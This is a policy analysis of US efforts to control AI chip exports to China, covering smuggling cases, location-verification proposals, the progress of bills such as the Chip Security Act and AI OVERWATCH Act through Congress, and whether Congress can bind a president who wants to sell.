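| **Supermicro:** a front company orders servers with false papers | No effect | Staff and brokers could report it | No effect |
| Shippers repack the servers and send them to China | Chips answer too slowly or not at all | Shipping staff could report it | No effect |
| Conspirators set out replicas for inspectors | Replicas cannot answer | Warehouse staff could report it | No effect |
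| **ByteDance:** chips arrive at the Malaysian site | Chips pass | Nothing unlawful to report | Supplier needs a license |
| ByteDance uses the chips from China | Chips pass | Only unlicensed use is reportable | Applies above a size threshold |

A location check would probably have worked best against the Supermicro scheme. The front company started buying in 2024, so chips from its first orders would already have been unresponsive or far away when the $510 million of servers left in spring 2025, and the manufacturer could have refused further orders. A replica with a real serial number still cannot sign a message with a real chip's key. The case also shows the danger of the inventory option in the June 2026 text of the Chip Security Act, because the conspirators prepared for a check in which someone counts boxes and reads labels.

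A reward might have exposed the scheme even earlier. If BIS had collected the maximum fine on the $510 million of servers, a whistleblower could have earned up to $306 million. The front company probably could not have paid such a fine, and Supermicro would contest any claim that it was responsible. But tips clearly help, as they did in the Thai case, and an anonymous tip started Singapore's fraud investigation into server shipments, according to Fortune (2025).

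For ByteDance, only a remote access rule would have made a difference. BIS's rule applies to data centers that provide more than 12 million TPP to companies based in China or another covered country, Stan (2026), in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, reports. Using the TPP of each chip:

B200s: 12,000,000 / 36,000 = 333

H200s: 12,000,000 / 15,832 = 758

That is low enough to cover any site built for a large Chinese company. But if BIS counts each data center separately, a developer could rent 300 B200s at each of ten sites. This arrangement would be awkward for training one large model but would work well for running finished models.

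Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license, so the rule covers installed chips as well as new shipments. BIS would most need the legal authority in Lawler's Remote Access Security Act when applying the rule to installed chips.

The rule also exempts recommendation systems for online shops and social media. ByteDance runs TikTok, so it has an obvious lawful use for a large cluster. The same chips could train a language model at night, and a location check could not detect the change in use.

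### Whether BIS could act on the results

BIS has little money for this work. Congress gave it about $191 million for fiscal 2024 to cover every product it controls. Prosecutors say servers worth more than twice that amount went to China in three weeks of 2025. If the Chip Security Act covered 2 million chips and 1% did not respond to a location check in a given month, the ten extra employees that the Congressional Budget Office expects would have to account for 20,000 chips. Many of these failures would share a cause, such as a broken connection at one data center, but the employees would still have to find it.

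There seems to be no published field test of location verification. CSET's results came from simulations, and Nvidia has deployed its Fleet Intelligence software without publishing how often it raises false alarms or misses a moved chip. In a convincing test, testers would move some chips without telling the people who run the checks, then report how many of the moved chips were found and how long that took.

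Even an accurate check works only on chips that are switched on and connected. If a buyer keeps servers in boxes, the check provides no information about them until a deadline passes. Chips sold before the requirement may lack the necessary firmware. An alert about one customer does not cover orders the customer places under another name. Supermicro's compliance team had already stopped sales to Megaspeed when, according to prosecutors, Liaw turned to the Japanese company.

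## How far the bills have got and why

Congress has enacted only one of the bills in the table below, and that law merely requires the Commerce Department to report on export licenses. Three others came close to enactment in early December 2026, when congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairs agreed to attach them to the defense bill for fiscal year 2027. That stage is marked "cleared" in the table.

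| Bill | Lead sponsors | What it would do | Furthest recorded stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLOUD AI Act (H.R. 4683) | Jeff Jackson (D), Lawler (R) | Restrict chip rentals to Chinese companies | Introduced, July 2023 |
| ENFORCE Act (H.R. 8315) | McCaul (R), Krishnamoorthi (D) | Let BIS control exports of AI models | House committee approval, May 2024 |
| Remote Access Security Act (H.R. 8152, later H.R. 2683) | Lawler (R) | Let BIS regulate rented access | Passed the House, September 2024 and January 2026 |
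| Stop Stealing Our Chips Act | Rounds (R), Warner (D) | Pay people who report smuggling | Introduced, April 2025 |
| Chip Security Act (S. 1705, H.R. 3447) | Cotton (R), Huizenga (R) | Require location checks | House committee approval, March 2026; cleared, December 3, 2026 |
| Maintaining American Superiority by Improving Export Control Transparency Act (H.R. 1316) | Ronny Jackson (R) | Require annual licensing reports | Became law, August 19, 2025 |
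| No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act | Krishnamoorthi (D) | Ban each sale unless Congress approves it | Introduced, August 22, 2025 |
| GAIN AI Act (S. 3150, H.R. 5885) | Banks (R), Warren (D), Moolenaar (R) | Give American buyers first claim | Passed the Senate within the defense bill, October 9, 2025; later dropped |
| SAFE Chips Act | Ricketts (R), Coons (D) | Deny licenses for 30 months | Introduced, December 4, 2025 |
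| RESTRICT Act (H.R. 6879) | Meeks (D) | Prohibit sales of the most advanced chips | Introduced, December 18, 2025 |
| AI OVERWATCH Act (H.R. 6875, S. 4456) | Mast (R), Banks (R), Warren (D) | Ban Blackwell sales and review others | House committee approval, January 21, 2026; cleared, December 3, 2026 |
| MATCH Act | Ricketts (R), Schumer (D) | Restrict chipmaking equipment | House committee approval by July 2026; cleared, December 3, 2026 |

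### Bills that offered BIS more power, 2023 and 2024

Jackson's CLOUD AI Act of July 2023 would have restricted rentals directly, and it got no further than introduction. The two bills that advanced in 2024 instead proposed giving BIS new powers to use as it saw fit.

One was the Enhancing National Frameworks for Overseas Restriction of Critical Exports (ENFORCE) Act, which dealt with AI models, not chips. Michael McCaul, the Texas Republican who then chaired the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it in May 2024 with Moolenaar, Krishnamoorthi and another Democrat, Susan Wild of Pennsylvania. It would have given BIS clear authority to require licenses for exporting AI systems that threatened national security, and to stop Americans from helping foreigners build them. Its supporters worried that BIS had only weak legal authority to control a model that anyone could download.

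The committee approved the bill by a large majority that month, but the full House never voted on it. Even without the bill, BIS issued the AI Diffusion Rule in January 2025, which controlled the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model) of the most powerful closed models, but not of models whose developers publish their weights. BIS evidently thought that existing law already let it control at least the closed models.

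Lawler's Remote Access Security Act passed the House in September 2024 and went to the Senate Banking Committee, which did not act on it. Both bills died when that Congress ended on January 3, 2025, as all unfinished bills do.

McCaul, a Republican, wanted to give the Commerce Department more power under a Democratic president, but two years later his Republican successor, Mast, wanted to take power away from it under a Republican president. The direction of policy had changed. In 2024 most members who followed the subject expected BIS to tighten controls and wanted to help, but by late 2025 they were trying to stop it from loosening them.

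### How the GAIN AI Act passed the Senate and then disappeared

Axios' *Congress blinks on AI and China national security fears* (2025) gave chip legislation "steep odds" in September but said the GAIN AI Act could advance. Bloomberg Government's *AI Chip Export Limits on Nvidia Gain Support Before Senate Vote* (2025) reported that lobbying was already intensifying, with supporters pressing Senate leaders to keep the act in the defense bill. The Senate passed the defense bill on October 9 by 77 votes to 20, with the GAIN AI Act still in it.

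That vote is weak evidence of what senators thought of chip exports, because they were voting on the whole defense bill. The House had passed its own version in September without the measure, so negotiators had to decide whether to keep it.

Sacks was already urging senators to remove the provision. Nvidia compared it to Biden's AI Diffusion Rule, MeriTalk reported. The comparison was weak on substance but shrewd, because it could lead a Republican White House to see a Republican senator's bill as Biden's policy. On December 3, 2025, Huang met Trump and then spoke privately with the Republicans on the Senate Banking Committee. Negotiators released the final text a few days later without the GAIN AI Act.

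The Star's *Trump’s decision to sell AI chips to China under pressure* (2026) credits Nvidia with persuading lawmakers to drop the measure. Nvidia did try to, but the White House also wanted it dropped, and pressure from either one might have been enough.

The Senate passed the final bill on December 17 by 77 to 20, the same count as in its earlier vote, so removing the GAIN AI Act apparently did not reduce the defense bill's net support there. A must-pass bill can help force a measure on a reluctant president, but it also lets negotiators drop a measure at little risk, because few of the measure's supporters will vote against the annual defense bill in protest. Trump signed the bill on December 18, the day Mast introduced the AI OVERWATCH Act.

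### Committee and floor votes in early 2026

House Republicans started 2026 trying to build support for several export bills and a larger BIS budget, according to Axios' *GOP effort to thwart chip sales to China gains steam* (2026). On January 12 the House passed Lawler's remote access bill again, 369 to 22. BIS announced its H200 rule the next day.

Mast's committee was presenting the AI OVERWATCH Act as a way to help the White House manage chip sales, but Sacks wrote "Correct" when he reposted a social media post that described the bill as an assault on the president's authority.

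A few days before the committee met, about a dozen conservative influencers attacked the bill within two days of each other. Khawam notes that their posts shared phrases and that two had the same typo, a lowercase L in place of the I in "AI". Several posts claimed that the bill, which a Republican chairman had written and mostly Republicans had cosponsored, was a Democratic plan that would let Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, approve chip sales to China. The publication Model Republic linked some of the accounts to a public relations firm with a history of undisclosed paid campaigns, but it did not identify who, if anyone, had paid for the posts. Mast blamed Huang and his "paid minions", though no public evidence ties Nvidia to the posts.

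Despite the campaign, Republicans on the committee joined Democrats in approving the bill on January 21 by 42 votes to 2, with one member voting present. In March the committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 to 0, and by July it had also approved a version of the MATCH Act.

The AI OVERWATCH Act then stalled before reaching the House floor. The Star expected Trump to veto it if it reached him as a separate bill. The prospect of a veto gave Republican leaders little reason to schedule a vote that would divide them from the president and probably change nothing.

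The Senate moved more slowly than the House. Axios' *Anthropic CEO's Hill blitz boosts China chip ban* (2026) reported that in February, after meeting Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Warren told reporters that she and Banks would introduce a bill banning some chip sales to China. They introduced it at the end of April. On June 11, Feith (2026) praised a "historic package of bills" on export controls in testimony to the Senate Banking Committee, but the senators were still considering whether to take them up. The House had first sent the committee a remote access bill a year and nine months earlier.

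### Three bills and a stalled defense bill

The sponsors bypassed the committee by using the Senate's defense bill, whose managers agreed in mid-July to put the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act in their manager's amendment. *Chips bills poised for NDAA ride* (2026), a news item reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, took this as a sign of broad support among senior senators. Roger Wicker, the Mississippi Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee and is in charge of the defense bill, had agreed to include them.

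The MATCH Act would press allies to stop selling certain chipmaking equipment to Chinese chipmakers and servicing it for them. It would apply American controls to foreign companies such as ASML of the Netherlands and Tokyo Electron of Japan if their governments did not act within 150 days. The Dutch government objected. According to Faisal, negotiators later softened the servicing rules, so that companies would need American permission to maintain restricted machines in China but would not be banned outright from doing so.

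The defense bill, which was meant to carry the chip measures, then stalled in the Senate. On July 14 a motion to begin considering it won 50 votes to 46, ten short of the 60 it needed. Democrats voted no because they opposed the war with Iran and the bill's cost, not because of chips.

The House also struggled to pass the defense bill. The Congressional Research Service records that on June 30 members rejected the first set of rules for debating it, 198 to 224. Leaders tried again three weeks later and won, 214 to 211. The bill passed on July 22 by 216 to 212. The chip controls had cleared committee almost unanimously, but they now depended on a bill with much narrower support.

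The House text apparently contained none of the three measures. Mast, Huizenga and Lawler had all asked in June to attach chip provisions, but House leaders chose which amendments reached the floor. House Republican Cloakroom's *H.R. 8800* lists those amendments in roughly alphabetical order by sponsor. It includes proposals from Mast on unused leave and troops' workload and one from Huizenga on sharing missile technology with Australia and Britain, but nothing where Lawler's name should appear. The provision closest to chip policy came from Darin LaHood, an Illinois Republican, and was against Pentagon purchases of certain Chinese-made silicon carbide semiconductors, which are used in power electronics, not AI.

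This does not prove House leaders opposed the bills, since they often leave matters that belong to another committee for the final negotiations. But they had kept Moolenaar's version of the GAIN AI Act off the floor in 2025, so the sponsors could not count on their support.

The delay gave the industry time to organize. On September 3 groups led by the Information Technology Industry Council, whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google, urged congressional leaders to keep the Chip Security Act out of the defense bill. They argued in a letter, quoted in Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026), that merely "creating the impression" of growing government control over American technology was harmful. The sponsors could hardly have answered this objection by redrafting the bill, because any tracking law would create that impression. The objection became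 harder to defend in November, when Nvidia decided to require tracking software from many of its own customers.

Later that month, Senate Democrats used Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington to demand votes on the bills. Schumer accused Trump of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that the administration had put in place "the most rigorous export control regime in modern history", but did not say whether Trump would sign the bills. The Democrats' own votes in July, however, had helped to hold up the defense bill that included the chip bills. By the time of Xi's visit, the Senate was not expected to return to the defense bill until after the November elections.

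### Where the bill stood on December 7

After the elections, leaders of both chambers agreed to include the three measures in a year-end defense package. They still needed the approval of Tim Scott, the Banking Committee's chairman, who gave it on December 3, shortly before he opened the hearing with Huang. Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026) quotes Politico's report that this was the first time he had signaled support for the bills.

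By December 7, 2026, none of the three bills had become law. Negotiators had not released the final text when Scott's agreement became public, and Banks was still urging the Senate to pass it, according to IANS's *Republican Senator says US must pass chip export-control law now* (2026). If the compromise text does not become law by January 3, 2027, the sponsors will have to start again in the next Congress.

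Since fiscal 1977, defense bills have become law an average of 45 days into the fiscal year, or in mid-November. A December finish is therefore late but not alarming, and last year's bill became law on December 18.

Two serious obstacles remain. Senate Democrats would have a strong reason to block a final bill that kept the House's voter eligibility measure, and Trump does not appear to have said whether he accepts the chip provisions. In Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026), Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said Trump would have to sign almost anything in the defense bill because he wants more military spending and money for the war. West is probably right about a finished bill, but the pressure to sign would not have saved the GAIN AI Act, which opponents removed before there was a bill to sign.

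In the same report, Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the measures would pass. He gave his estimate before Scott's agreement was widely known, so a somewhat higher figure now seems reasonable. His group works on AI safety policy and is not a neutral forecaster.

### Why 2026 went further than 2025

The two defense bills make a useful comparison, because the sponsors used the same vehicle both times and got different results.

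| | Fiscal 2026 defense bill | Fiscal 2027 defense bill |
|---|---|---|
| Chip measures | GAIN AI Act | AI OVERWATCH, Chip Security and MATCH Acts |
| Senate floor | Passed with the measure, 77–20 | Failed to begin debate, 50–46 |
| House text | Left it out | Apparently left all three out |
| White House | Lobbied against it | Took no public position |
| Nvidia | Opposed | Opposed, then accepted limits in principle on November 30 |
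| Outcome | Negotiators dropped it | Leaders agreed to include all three |

The measure that had passed the Senate failed, while the three that had passed neither chamber were closer to becoming law. Floor votes evidently matter less than the private consent of perhaps six people: the leaders of each chamber, the chairs of the Armed Services committees, and the chairs of the committees with jurisdiction over exports.

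White House opposition is the best explanation for the failure in 2025. Republicans controlled both chambers, and a president of their own party was asking them to drop one provision from a long bill. White House opposition explains 2026 less well, because nearly every Republican on Mast's committee voted for the AI OVERWATCH Act even though Sacks opposed it in January.

The administration may have had less to lose the second time. The GAIN AI Act could have blocked the H20 sales that Trump had just approved, whereas the package's Blackwell ban and remote access language largely match BIS's current policy. Trump still has reasons to object, because the package would cancel the H200 licenses and limit what he can offer Xi. But H200 shipments had already stopped, and Nvidia itself had asked Congress to set limits.

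Committee jurisdiction explains the delay better than it explains the final result. The House Foreign Affairs Committee repeatedly approved bills that the Senate Banking Committee then left pending. Adding the measures to the defense bill meant they no longer depended on the Banking Committee's schedule, but Scott, its chairman, still had to agree, and his was the last agreement needed. He has not explained why he waited until December.

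Lobbying gets much of the blame for the GAIN AI Act's defeat. At the December 3 hearing, Banks told Huang that Nvidia had spent $5 million and hired dozens of lobbyists to fight his bill, and asked why the company now claimed to favor it. If the figure is right, Nvidia spent only about 12 minutes' worth of its revenue that fall. Huang's access to the president probably helped the company more than the spending did.

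Industry opinion does not match the outcomes either. In 2025 Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic supported the GAIN AI Act, but it failed. In 2026 the main trade groups opposed the new bills, with Anthropic the notable exception, but the bills advanced. Corporate lobbying seems to work best when it gives the White House reasons to do what it already wants.

Attaching chip export controls to larger bills was probably necessary, since no separate bill restricting chip exports has passed both chambers. But the GAIN AI Act was attached to one and still did not become law, and in 2026 this approach tied the chip bills to disputes over Iran, military spending and voter registration. A separate vote on the Chip Security Act might well have succeeded in July, but nobody with the power to schedule one did so.

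The Nvidia scandal is another factor. *Why Republicans Joining Dems in Pledges to Go After Chip Export Controls*, from Talking Points Memo, described growing anti-Nvidia feeling in both parties in November. Nash (2026), in *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties*, reported that Huang's return to the company prompted more calls for limits. Mollman and Feldman (2026), in *Jensen Huang hearing*, reported that Katie Britt, an Alabama Republican, suggested to Huang at the hearing that his mistakes showed arrogance more than naivety.

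The bills got into the Senate package four months before Huang resigned, so the scandal cannot explain that step, though it plausibly explains the last ones. House leaders had left the measures out in July, Scott had never endorsed them, and Nvidia was lobbying against them in September. All three changed course, or at least did so publicly, within about three weeks of the resignation becoming news.

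Republicans also lost both chambers in the November elections, so Mast, Moolenaar and Scott had only until early January to pass export bills as chairmen. Nvidia and the White House could expect stricter proposals from the Democrats who would replace them, which made a deal in December more attractive. Mast published the licensing figures in those weeks too. I think the change happened so quickly mostly because of the scandal, but the deadline would have pushed the same people in the same direction anyway.

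Steinhauser offers a more cynical account, in which Trump gets Huang back at Nvidia and lawmakers get more control over chip exports in return. Trump called Huang twice while Huang was out of the job, and Vice President JD Vance offered to have officials reassure Nvidia's board. But there is no public evidence of a bargain, and the main Republican sponsors wanted these bills long before Huang needed help.

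### What the public thinks

Americans polled favor limits on chip sales to China, though not as strongly as the bills' sponsors claim. The Reagan Institute's *2026 Reagan National Defense Survey* (2026) polled Americans in the days after the midterm elections. According to IANS, 64% thought semiconductor trade policy should prioritize preventing a Chinese military advantage in AI, while 24% preferred to let American companies sell their technology abroad. Asked more directly whether the government should strictly limit sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, 57% were in favor and 36% against.

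The lead fell from 40 points to 21 when the question did not mention a Chinese military advantage, so the wording probably matters a good deal. Banks said at the institute's defense forum that "over 60 per cent" of Americans believe the country should not send its highest-end chips to China. That seems to combine the number from the first question with a stronger version of the second, and people who want strict limits do not necessarily want a ban.

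Neither question was about who should set the limits, which is the subject of most of these bills. Someone who wants strict limits could be satisfied with BIS's current policy on Blackwell chips. The questions also didn't mention older chips such as the H200, on which Congress and the administration disagree most.

Other polling shows that the public is less hostile to China than the debate in Congress might suggest. More than half of Americans, including a growing number of Republicans, favor cooperation and engagement with the country, according to *As Fears of China Wane, Americans Favor Greater Engagement with Beijing* (Kafura, 2026), from the Chicago Council on Global Affairs. People can want friendlier relations and still oppose selling China the best chips, but a president who sold some would not necessarily be defying public opinion.

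Voters do not seem to have changed the result at any point in this history. A member who supports limits can cite the survey, but few members are likely to lose a seat for voting either way. The Senate passed the defense bill with the GAIN AI Act in October 2025 and without it in December, with 77 votes each time. The senators who voted for the bill do not seem to have worried much about how voters at home would react to the change.

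## Could Congress bind a president who wants to sell?

Congress could bind a president who wants to sell only with a law that blocks sales by default. The AI OVERWATCH Act would do this for Blackwell chips, at least for 18 months to two years. For the H200, it would give Congress information and time, but the president could still allow sales unless two-thirds of each chamber voted to block them.

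### Why Congress cannot veto a license by itself

In 1974 an immigration judge allowed Jagdish Rai Chadha, a former student whose visa had expired, to stay in the United States. The law let either chamber of Congress reverse such a decision alone, and the House did so in 1975. In *INS v. Chadha* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down that power 7–2. To change the legal rights of people outside Congress, both chambers have to pass a measure and send it to the president to sign or veto.

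Blocking Nvidia's license to sell to Tencent would change Nvidia's legal rights, so the same rule applies. Congress could not give the House Foreign Affairs Committee, or even both chambers together, the power to cancel a license without involving the president. If a bill tried to, a court might strike down only the veto, as the Court did in Chadha's case, and leave BIS with its licensing power and no check on it.

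The law on arms sales once had a veto of this kind, which let the two chambers together block a sale without the president's signature. In February 1986, Congress replaced it with a joint resolution, which the president can veto. That April, President Reagan proposed selling Sidewinder, Harpoon and Stinger missiles to Saudi Arabia. The Senate voted against the sale by 73 to 22 and the House by 356 to 62, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Arms Sales* (2024). Those votes would have blocked the sale under the old law, but Reagan vetoed the resolution and dropped the Stingers from the sale. The Senate voted 66 to 34 to override him, one vote short of the required two-thirds.

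### The votes and the clock

With every seat filled and every member voting, an override takes:

House: 435 × 2/3 = 290 votes

Senate: 100 × 2/3 = 66.7, so 67 votes

If the president vetoes a bill blocking a sale, either 146 representatives or 34 senators are enough to sustain the veto. Democrats will control both chambers from January 2027, but they would almost certainly need Republican votes to override a veto.

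Congress would also have little time to override a veto. Suppose BIS sends the committees a license application on day 0 and a senator introduces a resolution the next day. The Senate committee has ten days to act, so the Senate might vote on day 12. If the House committee cooperated, the House could pass the same text by day 15 and send it to the president on day 16. The Constitution gives the president ten days to decide, not counting Sundays, so a veto could come as late as day 28. Under H.R. 6875, the original AI OVERWATCH Act, a resolution counts only if it is enacted before day 30, so both chambers would have about a day to override the veto.

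Real cases have taken about twice as long. In 1986 the Senate held its override vote 58 days after Reagan formally proposed the sale. In 2019 it voted on overriding President Trump's vetoes of three resolutions, 66 days after the administration announced the sales.

Congress could still pass a law against a chip sale after the 30 days. It can block an arms sale at any time before delivery, and weapons often take years to deliver. But Nvidia could ship chips from stock within days of getting a license.

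The later versions of the bill give Congress less power to block a sale than the original did. The Senate bill, S. 4456, does not provide for a disapproval resolution. BIS would have to wait 30 days, but opponents of a sale would need to pass an ordinary bill, which usually requires 60 Senate votes to end debate. Mast's June 2026 amendment provides for a resolution but leaves out the Senate's fast-track procedure.

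Both texts extend the wait to 60 days for files that arrive between July 10 and September 7, so BIS could no longer time a file so that the wait expires during the August recess. In Mast's amendment, though, the resolution would still have to become law within 30 days, which is probably a drafting mistake. Faisal reports that the December package gives Congress a 30-day window to block licenses. Negotiators may have restored the resolution, or the phrase may just describe the waiting period.

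### Fifty years of arms sales

Khawam writes that members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block arms sales since the mid-1970s, and that none has stopped a sale. Both chambers first passed such a resolution in 1986, according to Good Authority's *Yes, Trump can override Congress and sell weapons to Saudi Arabia*.

In May 2019, Secretary of State Mike Pompeo declared an emergency to push through 22 arms transfers to Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Jordan. The declaration removed the waiting period, so the sales could proceed while Congress was still voting. The Senate passed resolutions against all 22, and the House passed three of them. Trump vetoed those three on July 24, and the Senate failed to override him five days later. President Biden's secretary of state, Antony Blinken, later used the same emergency power for sales to Ukraine and Israel.

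Supporters of congressional review can point to cases where objections changed a sale without blocking it. In 1981 the House voted against selling AWACS radar planes to Saudi Arabia. Reagan then made written commitments about the sale, and the Senate let it go ahead. Congress later required him to certify, before delivering the planes, that those commitments had been met. In 2016 members objected to using American aid to help Pakistan buy eight F-16 fighters. The State Department told Pakistan to use its own money, and Pakistan did not accept the offer before it expired.

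In each of these cases, Congress had more than a right to be notified. In 1981 the two chambers could still have stopped the sale without Reagan's signature, a power that *Chadha* removed two years later. In 1986 Reagan came within one vote of losing. In 2016 the dispute was over U.S. funding. The Congressional Research Service thinks congressional opposition may also have discouraged presidents from proposing some sales, which would leave little public record.

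### Whether chip licenses would follow the same pattern

Three hundred resolutions in 50 years is about six a year. If senators contested all 100 or so of the extra applications that BIS expected each year under its H200 policy, and debated each for the full ten hours, they would spend about 1,000 hours a year on chip sales. They could combine votes, as they did in 2019 when they passed 20 resolutions at once, but Nvidia could reapply after a sale was blocked. A resolution under Mast's amendment could identify a license only by the buyer and the number and type of chips. If Congress blocked 100,000 H200s for Tencent, Nvidia could apply to sell it 90,000, and the process would start again.

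The informal stage of arms sales review would also be hard to copy. Khawam explains that it survives because both branches benefit. The State Department avoids a public quarrel that could embarrass a friendly government and avoids provoking Congress into passing stricter laws. The Trump administration, which overrode a hold on arms for Israel in 2025, would have even less reason to respect a hold on chips for Alibaba, because a quarrel would not embarrass an ally. Chinese buyers also don't pay with American aid that Congress could withhold.

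Chip sales might be easier to change in that Nvidia can halve an order or accept another inspection without causing a diplomatic incident. A company answering congressional subpoenas also has reason to avoid a fight. Notice might therefore lead to tighter conditions on some licenses, but it probably would not stop a large sale that the president had personally promised to Xi.

### Which designs bind

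The table ranks the designs from strongest to weakest against a president who wants to sell and is willing to use the veto.

| Design | What the president needs in order to sell | What Congress needs in order to stop the sale |
|---|---|---|
| Ban with no waiver | A new law | Nothing |
| Approval of each sale (No Advanced Chips for the CCP Act) | A new law for that sale | Nothing |
| Mandatory denial (AI OVERWATCH Act, Blackwell) | The end of the lock period, then higher thresholds | Nothing at first, then a new law |
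| Certification (AI OVERWATCH Act, H200) | Signed certifications and a 30-day wait | A law, passed over a veto |
| Disapproval within 30 days (H.R. 6875) | A 30-day wait | A resolution, passed over a veto |
| Reporting (the 2025 transparency law) | Nothing before the sale | A law, passed over a veto |

Under a ban or an approval requirement, 218 representatives or 51 senators could block a sale, and 41 senators could usually do so with a filibuster. Opponents would need 290 representatives and 67 senators under a disapproval procedure, because they would have to override a veto.

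Mandatory denial is a little weaker than a ban, even before the lock period ends, because it binds BIS rather than the exporter. If BIS wrongly issued a license, Nvidia could argue that it had relied on the government's permission.

Certification ranks above disapproval because it can require an official to state a fact. S. 4456 would make BIS certify that the US government "has no information indicating" that the buyer supports the Chinese military, intelligence services, surveillance or cyber operations. BIS could then no longer rely on audits and a written promise alone. A disapproval procedure adds less because Congress can already pass a law against a sale. Its main benefit is the fast track in the Senate.

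Khawam would prefer notice and review for Blackwell chips too, without an emergency waiver, because a ban can outlast the reasons for it. Notice and review would suit a president who wanted Congress's cooperation, but the 300 failed resolutions Khawam counts are a good argument for mandatory denial if a president does not want that cooperation.

### The constitutional arguments

Congress has a stronger constitutional case than the president. Article I gives it the power to regulate commerce with foreign nations, and presidents control exports mainly under laws Congress has passed. Khawam counts four comprehensive laws since 1949 on exports of goods with both civilian and military uses. Congress has also banned some exports itself. The arms export law prohibits weapons sales to state sponsors of terrorism, although the president can waive the ban after notifying Congress.

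In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court ruled that President Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War. Justice Robert Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a president's power is at its lowest when he acts against the will of Congress. A president who licensed a chip after Congress had told BIS not to would be in that position.

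*United States v. Curtiss-Wright Export Corp.* (1936) is poor support for defying Congress, because it upheld an arms embargo that Congress had authorized. Supporters of presidential power often cite it because the Court called the president the "sole organ" of the nation in foreign relations. *Zivotofsky v. Kerry* (2015) helps them more. The Court struck down a law on how passports should describe Jerusalem, because only the president can recognize foreign governments and their territory. A president could argue that offering chips to Xi is similar diplomacy, but the argument would probably fail because selling processors to Alibaba is commerce in the ordinary sense and doesn't recognize any government or territory.

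A better objection to the lack of a waiver concerns policy more than law. A president might want to trade chips for rare earth metals if Beijing cut them off, and under the AI OVERWATCH Act he would have to ask Congress first, at least for Blackwell, which could delay the trade by weeks in a crisis. This is a possible counterexample to Khawam's view that no plausible emergency would require sending advanced chips to China.

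### How an administration could soften the law

An administration that did not want to break the law openly could interpret it narrowly. S. 4456 makes this harder by fixing the formulas for TPP and performance density as they stood on January 1, 2026, so BIS could not raise the ceiling by changing them. It also clarifies that the 10% cap on ownership of a trusted company applies to the combined stake of all investors from countries of concern, which H.R. 6875 left unclear.

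Other terms leave BIS more discretion. The stricter limits on new chips depend on when a chip was "first marketed for sale", so if Nvidia released an H200 with faster memory in 2027, BIS could call it an old product and license it. BIS would also have to decide which chips are "designed or marketed" for data centers, and therefore which chips the law covers.

The supply certification has become easier to sign. The one in H.R. 6875 covered all American demand, but S. 4456 requires BIS to certify only that a license will not harm the defense industrial base, including the availability of chips and their parts for Americans. An official could certify in good faith that a license for 10,000 H200s would not cause such harm.

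Missing the deadline under the AI OVERWATCH Act would hurt an administration that wants to sell chips, because a late strategy would prolong the freeze on H200 licenses. Under the Chip Security Act, a late rule would help it by postponing the location checks. The bill text that Rehman quotes requires checks only "to the maximum extent practicable", using techniques that are feasible and appropriate when the law passes. Commerce could use those words to justify a weak rule, although Nvidia's own tracking software would make such a rule harder to defend.

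Trump could also say how he interprets the law when he signs it. Presidents of both parties have signed defense bills while declaring they would interpret certain provisions in line with their constitutional powers.

### The TikTok precedent

The law on TikTok's ownership is a recent example of a president not enforcing a statute. Congress passed it in April 2024 with large majorities in both parties. It barred app stores and hosting companies from serving TikTok after January 19, 2025, unless its Chinese owner, ByteDance, sold the American business. The Supreme Court upheld it unanimously two days before the deadline.

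On his first day back in office, Trump ordered the Justice Department not to enforce the TikTok law for 75 days, and he repeatedly extended the order. The law allowed only one extension, of up to 90 days, and only if the president certified progress toward a sale. Attorney General Pam Bondi assured companies including Apple and Google in writing that they had not broken the law by carrying the app. ByteDance completed a deal for the American business in January 2026, a year after the law's deadline.

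The same approach would be riskier for a chipmaker. Criminal violations of ECRA carry up to 20 years in prison, and the government generally has five years to bring a case. If Nvidia shipped Blackwell chips to China without a license in 2027, prosecutors could charge it until 2032, three years into the next president's term. A pardon could remove the criminal risk but would not stop congressional investigations or restore Nvidia's reputation. Its lawyers would probably insist on a license. A president who wanted to sell would therefore need BIS officials to issue licenses that the law prohibited, which is more conspicuous than leaving a law unenforced.

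### Who could sue

If BIS issued an unlawful license, it is hard to see who could challenge it in court. ECRA's exemption from ordinary court review would presumably cover the AI OVERWATCH Act, because the Act would become part of ECRA. Neither H.R. 6875 nor S. 4456 creates a new right to sue.

A challenger could still claim that BIS had acted entirely outside its powers. The Supreme Court allows such claims only in extreme cases, and in *Nuclear Regulatory Commission v. Texas* (2025) it compared them to a "Hail Mary pass". The claim would be about as strong as possible if BIS had issued a license that a statute plainly forbids. The challenger would also have to show a concrete injury. An American company waiting for the same chips might be able to do so, but a citizen worried about China's military would not.

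Individual members of Congress generally cannot sue a president for ignoring a law they voted for, under the Supreme Court's decision in *Raines v. Byrd* (1997). A whole chamber has a better chance, but the law is unsettled, and the chips could be in use in China long before a final ruling.

Exporters are the most likely to get a court to hear their case, but they would usually sue to be allowed to sell more. Nvidia could challenge the cancellation of its H200 licenses, for example. The 15% payment on H20 sales is legally doubtful, but the companies with the clearest right to object had agreed to pay it.

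Congress would therefore have to enforce the law mostly by political means. Mollman reports that some lawmakers have raised the possibility of taking export controls away from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, withholding money from his department or removing him. A White House official replied that Trump "maintains complete confidence in the secretary".

Congress would have to pass a law to take away Lutnick's authority, and Trump could veto it. It could withhold money without passing a law, because the Commerce Department needs new funding every year. But cutting BIS's small budget would also leave fewer people to catch smugglers. Congress would do better to withhold money from the secretary's own office, or to make that money depend on delivering license files on time.
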